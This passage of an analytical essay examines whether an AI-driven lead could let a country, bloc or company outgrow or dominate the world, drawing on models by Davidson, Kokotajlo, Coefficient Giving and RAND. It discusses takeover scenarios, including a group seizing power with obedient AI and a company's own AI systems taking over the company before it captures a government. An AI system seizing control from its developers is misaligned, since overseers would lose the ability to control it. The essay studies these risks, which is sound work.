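If the leader starts out growing 3% a year, its limit date is 33 years away. Its share of total output reaches 98% only in the last four months before that date, when its output is doubling every twelve weeks.

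Davidson argues that growth need not become nearly that fast. At 3% growth, an economy that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both later double every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings and makes the leader 128 times as large, but only after it has kept up this pace for 14 years. On the hyperbolic curve, the leader is only about seven times as large when it first reaches a two-year doubling time. Dominance therefore requires either extremely fast growth for a short time or very fast growth for more than a decade.

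### Trade and self-sufficiency

The first objection is that countries trade, so each can benefit from machines and inventions made in the others, and growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country could use the same AI and the other countries traded among themselves, their bloc would start with 75% and outgrow the United States. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

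Davidson replies that a lead in AI could take a country past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25% to over 70%. With the same relative growth, China's share would rise from about 20% to two thirds.

The British example gives this little support. Britain gained seven percentage points over four centuries, whereas the United States would have to gain almost fifty. Britain also never came close to outproducing the rest of the world.

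A bloc might reach a majority of world output more easily than a single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. They would lose that majority if any member left, since even without Australia, the smallest, their share would fall to 49%. A narrow majority also gives very little advantage for most of the race. A bloc that starts with 51% of output to its rivals' 49% is 1.4 times as large as they are after 90% of the time to its limit date, and five times as large after 99%.

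Even a country with a clear majority would depend on imports. Making advanced computer chips takes many specialized steps in different countries, and some of the machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. A country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what its suppliers know.

Davidson replies that the damage might be temporary. Suppose that ending trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. The country might not have to end trade at all. It could use the threat to negotiate terms that preserved its lead, or reduce its imports gradually.

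This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell by two thirds, from 60 to 20, and its rivals' fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader's advantage would be gone. Which side would lose more depends on who makes the parts that the other cannot replace.

### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to other countries. The leading country has to discover new technologies, which other countries can then copy. When the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved with longer reasoning. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and reverse-engineer robots and chips.

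The leader's companies would have strong reasons to spread its technology. AI can design a better robot, but factories and workers have to build it, and most of the world's are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany, which would then build the new robots there. Those robots could in turn build the next generation in Germany.

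A government could forbid such sales, but this would make its country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks preventing them would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and sees two ways this might happen. The United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries, extending their existing controls on chip exports. Or a small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to control the economy. Without such an effort, he expects a lot of diffusion, and the lead might be temporary unless the leader first used it to claim resources in space.

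### Precedent and deterrence

Members of a bloc might also hesitate to exclude others because they could be excluded themselves later. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

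Davidson lists several reasons why the bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. They might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that a smaller group couldn't use to justify leaving the others behind. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop regions from breaking away. Davidson finds the last two reasons the most convincing. But no single country has half of world output today, so of these two, only a shared ideology could hold a majority bloc together at first.

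A country may also outgrow others without gaining the power to dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to destroy its rivals' weapons before they could retaliate, though he called this more speculative. If he is right, economic growth would lead to dominance by giving the country a decisive military advantage.

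### Whether a company or a small country could do it

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, but it would start out much smaller. Davidson imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months.

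Davidson first estimated that capital would double about once a year just after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any work a person can) arrives. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later concluded that he should start from the end of a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software, when better technology might let capital double faster. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

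Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, considers Davidson too cautious. He argued that if AI made a country progress 100 times as fast as normal, people elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind would be far less capable.

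The disagreement over whether copying speeds up with growth greatly affects the size of the gap. Suppose copying takes five years. If technology doubles output every 25 years, the copier is about 13% behind. If it doubles output every year, the leader's output is 32 times the copier's. But if copying speeds up by the same factor as growth, the copier stays about 13% behind.

Kokotajlo concluded that with a six-month lead, China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He conceded that if the United States had more than ten times as much computing power as Israel, it would quickly catch up. His example therefore assumes that the United States would need another six months regardless of its computing power.

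A country with 1% of world output would need to grow 99-fold, or about 6.6 doublings, to match the rest of the world combined. To do this in six months, while other economies did not grow, it would have to double about every four weeks. Kokotajlo considers such speeds plausible because AI might find entirely new ways of making things. Nobody has seen an industry of any size grow at that pace, so the argument depends on what far more capable AI could do.

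### What happened after the Industrial Revolution

The last great acceleration in growth left many countries far behind. Output per head in Britain was roughly five times as high as in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high now, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The 1800 figure is rough because there are no direct estimates for Mali before 1950. A growth rate just 0.7 percentage points higher, sustained for 225 years, is enough to increase the ratio between two economies fivefold.

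Other countries closed much of the gap through *catch-up growth*, which is faster than growth at the frontier because a country can adopt technology that already exists. After the Second World War, Japan and South Korea went from a small fraction of American output per head to most of it, and China has reached roughly a third. By the crossover formula, a country that grows at 7% a year while the leader grows at 2% closes a tenfold gap in 46 years. In practice, catch-up growth slows as a country runs out of technology to copy, so it can help a country catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

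Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, investigated why some countries fell so far behind. They used two centuries of data on 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. They estimated how many years after its invention each technology reached each country and how intensively people there then used it. A later arrival shifts the curve of use over time to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down.

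Technologies took 42 years to arrive on average, but the delay has shrunk from 130 years for spindles to 49 for the telephone and 6 for the internet. It shrank faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. However, the gap in intensity of use has widened. Non-Western countries used old technologies such as spindles almost as much as Western countries did, but they lag much further behind in the use of newer ones.

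Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and the model accounts for about three quarters of this increase. In the model, late arrival explains half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and the gap in intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth. If that gap had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in the model would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

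Technology can therefore spread quickly without making incomes converge. This weakens the idea that diffusion would automatically stop a leader from pulling away. It gives Davidson's worry only limited support, however, because the countries that could threaten a leader's majority are large and already have advanced industries, unlike countries such as Mali, which fell behind without any effort by the leader to exclude them. Comin and Mestieri could not explain why intensity of use diverged. Geography hasn't changed, and institutions have, if anything, become more alike.

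### The same automation, ten years later

Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, modeled what a similar delay would do if AI made rich countries grow much faster. The model, described in *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), treats production as a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As machines get cheaper, they take over more tasks, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

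In the central case, the leading economies, which include China, take 15 years to automate everything. Their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year and stays there. The 18% figure comes from a theoretical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, so it is an assumption about a fully automated economy, not a forecast. Poorer countries go through the same change ten years later and get the same boost to growth.

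The delay comes from costs. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces an American worker who earns $65,000, but not a Malawian who earns $2,000. The difference is smaller than these wages suggest, because workers in poor countries also tend to produce less. Poor countries also have higher borrowing costs and less reliable electricity. If all this makes machines ten times less competitive with local labour, and their cost halves every three years, automation starts to pay about ten years later. Latham-Proença also points to Comin and Mestieri's data, in which slow adopters got personal computers, mobile phones and the internet six to eight years after fast ones, and adds a few years to account for less intensive use.

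The model compares a poor country with the same country without a delay. Once both versions have automated everything, the delayed one has missed ten years of extra growth at 16 percentage points a year:

ln(income without delay / income with delay) = 0.16 × 10 = 1.6

Because e^1.6 is 4.95, incomes in year 25 would be about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Poor countries would still grow rapidly in absolute terms. Their average income, now about $4,200 a year, would rise to roughly $22,000 with the delay and $108,000 without it. But if Mali grew with the delay, and its ordinary growth matched Britain's, the income gap between them would widen from 25-fold to about 125-fold.

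The result depends heavily on the delay and on how much work machines can take over. The table gives the factor by which incomes would be higher without a delay, calculated from the model's formulas under other assumptions.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over | Final growth rate | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
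| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

Early data suggest that AI is spreading unevenly. Anthropic (2025) found that people in richer countries use its models more; Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would suggest. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated that work in Europe and Central Asia is 50% more exposed to AI than work in sub-Saharan Africa, because fewer people there have the office jobs that AI affects most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. These figures concern today's AI, which does little physical work, and don't show how long the delay in automating farms and factories would be.

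Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, objected that many countries may never complete the automation curve. Electricity and computers still haven't spread fully through much of the world, generations after their invention. The few countries that caught up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and reinvesting the earnings. Robots could close off this path by doing the same work more cheaply in rich countries. Latham-Proença agrees that the model is probably too optimistic here, but says a lower endpoint for poor countries would strengthen the case for helping them catch up.

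Andersen's objection fits the history better than the model does, since intensity of use drove the divergence of the twentieth century. It also changes the outcome. If poor countries are only delayed, the relative gap stops widening once both groups grow at the same rate. But if rich countries settled at 18% growth and poor ones at 12.1%, the gap would double every 12 years for as long as those rates lasted.

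Other omissions could make the gap smaller. The model leaves out trade, but demand for minerals to build robots could raise incomes in the countries that mine them. Coefficient Giving expects only a limited effect, because few exports would benefit. AI could also shorten the delay by supplying skills that poor countries lack, for instance at a Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough engineers. And if the boost to growth were temporary, the gap would close again, because poor countries would still be receiving the boost after it ended in rich ones.

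### Economists who expect little acceleration

Both arguments assume that AI will make economies grow much faster, which most economists do not expect. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow about 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections. Asked to assume that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still predicted growth of only 3.5% in 2050. Economists gave that scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.

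The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not settle the dispute. The economists pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the modest effect of earlier technologies on growth. Potlogea and Ho note in *AI and explosive growth redux* that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year.

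Growth may accelerate slowly because the tasks left to people could hold everything else back. Suppose making a product takes ten equal steps and machines take over nine of them at no cost. All the workers can move to the tenth step, so output rises tenfold. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at that step. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such steps "weak links" and model their effect using American data since 1950. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

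The Coefficient Giving model is less affected by such bottlenecks, because a very large amount of automated work can make up for a small amount of human work. In its central case, no human tasks remain. Davidson's argument also depends on machines replacing nearly all labour, physical as well as mental. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, so they disagree with him largely about whether and when those links will disappear.

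Even economists who take large effects from AI seriously consider a wide range of near-term outcomes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the most modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

The value of a national lead depends largely on the growth rate. If both economies grow at 2.5% a year, a country 14 years ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as large. At 3.5%, the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress, it is 1.6 times as large, and at 18% it is 12 times as large.

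## AI developers with a lead of months

AI companies are rarely more than months ahead of their closest rivals, but their technology changes much faster than a national economy. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could let one AI project take over the world, even if progress were gradual and many projects contributed to it. A few months later he realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, though part of his argument still holds.

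### Why a short lead might be decisive

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected AI to develop as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading with and copying each other. On that view, no project could invent more than the rest of the world combined, and the others could unite against any leader. Kokotajlo accepted the comparison in the form used by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument then has four steps:

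1. Several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years were then.
3. A project can get that far ahead without out-inventing everyone else. It can use everything that others publish and add its own secret discoveries.
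4. It can keep those secrets for long enough. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't speed up as much as AI research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and loses half of that lead to leaks, spying and sales. He equates the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His multipliers actually give 5 to 50 years, so six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

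The historical step is also open to doubt. One commenter objected that the German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not supply it. Another pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world. A country with an eighth of the world's output needs three doublings to match the current total. An AI project that spends $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and needs nearly 17. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it three years later. (Cortés also had large local armies on his side, and a smallpox epidemic.)

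### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo traced the mistake to the third step. The leader's stock of secret ideas grows, but this doesn't keep the leader the same number of years ahead, because if everyone innovates ten times faster, a one-year lead requires ten times as many secret ideas.

In Kokotajlo's model, projects discover ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas they can use. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the follower repeats the leader's path some time later. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If they accelerate at 3 metres per second every second, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second one sets off. Once both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the first car is 90 metres ahead, almost seven times as far, but its lead is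 still three seconds.

Suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps both developers equally and provides most of their acceleration. The gap in capability between them grows a little, but the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks a lot.

For a numerical version, give the leader 1,000 ideas and the follower 900. In the first year the leader gains 100 ideas, 90 from public research and 10 of its own. The follower gains the same 90 and, with a tenth fewer ideas to work with, discovers 9 of its own. The gap widens by one idea, or 1%, while the leader's stock grows by 10%. If L is the leader's stock, r its growth rate and G the gap, then

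dG/dt = 0.1·r·G

The gap, G, has a tenth of the growth rate of the stock, L. When L has grown tenfold, G has grown by a factor of only 10^0.1, or 1.26. The follower is then gaining ideas about ten times as fast as at the start, so it needs only about an eighth as long as it did then to reach the leader's current position.

| Leader's ideas | Leader's new ideas per year | Gap if 90% are public | Time lead if 90% are public | Gap if all are secret | Time lead if all are secret |
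|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | about a year | 100 | about a year |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 6.5 weeks | 1,000 | about a year |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 158 | 6 days | 10,000 | about a year |

The time lead shrinks this much only because the follower also does secret research. If the follower published everything it found, the leader's secret ideas would stay at a tenth of its stock and its time lead at about a year. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. If all its rivals published everything, its secret ideas would approach 30% of its stock, a lead of more than three years at 10% growth. If a rival did as much secret research, the lead would shrink.

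### When a shrinking lead is still enough

A leader's power over its rivals depends on what it has that they lack, and a lead in months measures that only indirectly. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested tying the ability to dominate to the lead in ideas instead. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model. He wrote that it would gain support if data showed that the time lead needed for dominance had shrunk in proportion as invention sped up, but he had no such data.

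The second step of the original argument already implies something similar. If dominance takes 30 years at the ordinary pace and 3 years at ten times that pace, it takes the same number of ideas either way. A project that starts three years ahead has a tenth of the ideas it needs. In the 90% model, its lead has fallen to five months by the time the pace has risen tenfold, which is 14% of the three years it then needs. At a hundred times the ordinary pace, the lead is 20 days, or 18% of the time it then needs. As its lead in time shrinks, the project gets slightly closer to dominance but remains far from it. If both sides kept everything secret, the lead would stay at three years and become decisive as soon as the pace had risen tenfold.

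Whether the leader gains or loses ground also depends on how ideas turn into power. In the table, the leader starts with 11% more ideas than the follower, but has only 1.3% more by the time its stock has grown tenfold. If power depends on the overall level of technology, the leader has lost ground. If it depends on one or two inventions that the follower can't counter, the leader could be stronger, because it now has 126 ideas that the follower lacks, up from 100. But it would have to use them within six and a half weeks, before the follower found them. Building and deploying weapons takes time, so a lead this short would favour something that works immediately, such as a cyberattack.

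Leaks may also fail to keep up with research, as the fourth step assumes. Kokotajlo still expects this to make dominance more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He is unsure whether the effect is large enough to offset the automatic shrinking of time leads.

### States and companies

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. Companies let others use their technology because the payments fund further research. One that refuses to sell earns less and can buy less computing power, so it falls behind rivals that sell and reinvest. A project would already need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and Christiano would call a project that size a coalition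 of states.

Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies can run for years on investors' money. That is harder in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year and a company's funding stays flat for three years, that funding falls to an eighth of its original share of the economy. But a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could tax the whole growing economy to fund a secret project.

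Kokotajlo also replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He suggests that a company might use its technology to take over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting the United States, possibly after its own AI systems had taken over the company. In that case the distinction between states and companies matters less, but the company still has to gain control before the government notices and stops it.

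### Building on the leader's model

An AI company sells a product that can help its rivals do research. The economist Parker Whitfill uses OpenAI's models as an example. Suppose GPT-6 helps train GPT-7, and GPT-7 helps train GPT-8. If OpenAI releases GPT-8, a rival can use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The rival is then ahead and has spent far less.

OpenAI could also use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and it would have GPT-8 first, so the rival could overtake it only by working faster. But each release can still wipe out most of a lead. If a rival has as many chips as OpenAI and can do as much with GPT-8, the lead shrinks to the time between OpenAI finishing the model and releasing it, however long the lead was before.

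But the leader can keep its best models for itself. It could instead sell weaker general models, models that excel at one narrow task, or products its AI has made. It could also limit how much outsiders can use a model. If building GPT-9 takes the work of 100,000 copies of GPT-8, a rival that can rent only 1,000 copies would need about a hundred times as long.

Some AI companies already limit access to their models or to their models' reasoning. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors cannot train on it, and says that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its models' answers as training data. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's essay *2028* (2026), Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In the same essay, Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of large-scale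 *distillation*, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic competes with these companies and is asking for tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If the accusation is right, access limits have so far not kept Chinese companies from training on American models' answers.

A rival could still steal a model that the leader keeps internal. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit on a few storage devices, and a rival that stole them would immediately have the leader's best model. The rival would still need the chips to run many copies, and might need time to learn to use the model as well as its developers do. With a lead of a few months, the leader might have a better model by then.

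### The gap between American and Chinese models

The public gap between American and Chinese models narrowed for most of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from the financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence showing that Chinese models performed 10% to 15% worse than American ones on average over the previous year, 9% worse in May and 6% worse in June. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu topped a global ranking for autonomous coding tasks. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

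The gap between two developers' test scores can shrink while the leader's lead in time stays the same. Suppose that two developers improve equally fast, six months apart, and that a model's odds of solving a test problem double every three months. When the leader solves 50% of the problems, the follower solves 20%. When the leader solves 99%, the follower solves 96%. The gap has fallen from 30 percentage points to 3, but the follower is still six months behind. Harder tests would show a larger gap again.

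Estimates in months are rougher. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that tighter controls could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Its main reason is that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so discover better methods. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

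Chip controls could lengthen the gap by making Chinese companies release new models less often. Suppose a company releases a major model every six months, and a chip shortage stretches the interval to a year. Even if its research continued at the same pace, its newest public model would be up to a year old instead of up to six months, and three months older on average. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the gap could reach nine months and names a crackdown on distillation as another cause. This is a forecast, whereas the narrowing in test scores has already happened.

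### Faster research inside the leading companies

A lead could also widen if AI speeds up research for the company with the best AI. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on released and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

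Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), but other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

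These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't show whether its lead over rivals is growing. If its rivals had stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would gain almost a year of old-pace progress on them every year. If they had sped up equally, its lead in months would be unchanged, but each month would represent twice as much progress.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. AI was automating some of the work, but people were still involved. At the end of November, however, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, Google DeepMind credited recent gains in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Both statements could be true if AI had become important to the research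 without yet speeding it up overall, or if the research had sped up after the October report.

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI suggests that new ideas still come mostly from people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Using thousands of dollars of computing time, the agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' method. The test covered only one method, and AI could speed up research a great deal by running experiments, even if people supply the central idea. But as long as the best ideas come from people, those people can take their ideas with them when they change employers.

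### Models and methods that outsiders cannot see

Public scores compare only the models that companies have released. Suppose the best public Chinese model matches the best public American model of four months ago. If American companies use new models internally for three months before releasing them, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the gap in research tools is seven months. If both sides wait equally long, the gap is still four months. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private, so outsiders can't assume that only American companies have better models than the ones they've released.

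Secret methods are even harder to measure than secret models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is the hoarding in Kokotajlo's model, so outsiders can see the acceleration but not how many of the ideas behind it competitors already have. News of an acceleration can also arrive late. In November, METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

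Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would "go quiet" as AI began to speed up their work. If they do, rivals could keep gaining on the models that the leaders sell while falling further behind the ones that the leaders use to build their next models.

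## RAND's model of two competing AI economies

A country whose rivals catch up with its best AI models may still pull ahead by using AI more widely and spending the proceeds on data centres. Sytsma (2026) modelled this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report published in February for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. Sytsma examines when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence fades and when it keeps growing after its original cause has gone.

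Sytsma calls the second outcome a *decisive economic advantage*. He defines it as a state of competition in which an initial lead reinforces itself, so that no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. He does not claim that such a leader could dominate others by force. The leader also does not have to start with the larger economy, although it does in Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

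### Four gaps

The model follows a leader and a follower through four gaps:

- technology (T), or how productive each economy's AI and other methods are
- deployment (D), or how much labour each economy has once its working AI systems count as workers
- hardware (H), meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI
- capital (C), meaning all other machines and buildings

Kokotajlo measured leads in months, but Sytsma measures them as ratios. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means a ratio of 2:1, and 4.6 means 100:1. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so 2:1 becomes 4:1 after one doubling and 16:1 after two.

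Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps. With the signs arranged so that a, b and c are rates of self-correction, they are

dT/dt = φ − a·T + β·D

dD/dt = ξ − b·D + ρ·T − τ·(D − H)

dH/dt = ψ − c·H + μ·Y

The term with τ applies only when D is larger than H, that is, when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. Y is the income gap. The last column of the table gives the range Sytsma used in his simulations.

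| Term | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Outside advantages that widen the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware by a fixed amount per year | 0 to 1, for 3 to 24 months, then fading |
| a | How fast the technology gap closes through copying and catch-up research; negative if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than this | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| b | How fast the deployment gap closes, as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower adopts AI | 0.09 to 0.36 |
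| c | How fast the hardware gap closes, as the follower builds its own | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| β | How much a deployment gap widens the technology gap, because the leader learns from using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology gap widens the deployment gap, because better AI is useful for more tasks | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income gap widens the hardware gap, because the leader can invest more | 0.003 to 0.1 |
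| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Income depends on capital, technology and deployment. Capital gets a weight of 0.3, its usual share of national income:

Y = 0.3·C + 0.7·(T + D)

### The stability test

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the outside advantages have ended. Only two equations then matter:

dT/dt = −a·T + β·D

dD/dt = ρ·T − b·D

To find out whether the gaps close, look for a solution in which both change at the same proportional rate g. Replacing dT/dt by g·T and dD/dt by g·D gives

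(g + a)·T = β·D

(g + b)·D = ρ·T

Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling T·D leaves

(g + a)(g + b) = βρ

Suppose a and b are both positive, so that each gap would close on its own. The left side equals ab at g = 0 and rises as g rises. The gaps therefore grow if βρ is larger than ab, because one solution for g is positive, and close if βρ is smaller than ab, because both solutions are negative.

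For example, if the self-correction rates are 0.1 for technology and 0.2 for deployment, their product is 0.02. If both cross-feedbacks, β and ρ, are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps eventually shrink by about 4% a year. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gaps double about every 12 years. In the second case, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 1, which adds 0.2 a year to the technology gap while self-correction removes 0.1.

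Appendix A of Sytsma's report states the test for this case in two parts. In the notation used here, −(a + b) must be negative and ab − βρ must be positive. The first part always holds when both gaps correct themselves, so the only remaining requirement is that ab exceed βρ. If a is negative and b is positive, ab is negative, and the gaps grow however weak the cross-feedbacks are.

Suppose the leader has a constant outside advantage, such as better universities or cheaper energy, that adds 0.05 to its technology gap every year. In the converging example, the technology gap then settles at 1 and the deployment gap at 0.5, where self-correction cancels the yearly addition. The leader stays ahead for as long as the advantage lasts, but its lead stops growing. With the stronger cross-feedbacks, by contrast, the lead grows even without an outside advantage. The table, calculated from the equations,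 starts both races at an income ratio of 2:1, split equally between technology and deployment, and assumes that capital adjusts at once.

| | After 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-feedbacks of 0.1 | 1.6:1 | 1.4:1 | 1.1:1 | 1:1 |
| The same, plus a constant technology advantage of 0.05 a year | 2.5:1 | 3.0:1 | 3.9:1 | 4.5:1 |
| Cross-feedbacks of 0.2 | 3.3:1 | 8.2:1 | about 80,000:1 | no limit |

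### Scarce hardware and slow capital

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware is plentiful or scarce.

When capital adjusts quickly, investors immediately expand the leader's stock of machines and buildings to match its higher productivity, and Y equals T + D. When capital adjusts slowly, the leader has to build it up from savings. In that case, if T + D is 1, the leader's income is at first twice the follower's and eventually 2.7 times as high. At a depreciation rate of 10% a year, the adjustment is half complete after about ten years. The speed of adjustment doesn't affect the stability test when hardware is plentiful, because capital does not appear in the equations for technology and deployment.

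When hardware is scarce, the leader can only run as much AI as its hardware allows, so H takes the place of D in the technology and income equations. With fast capital,

dT/dt = −a·T + β·H

dH/dt = μ·T − (c − μ)·H

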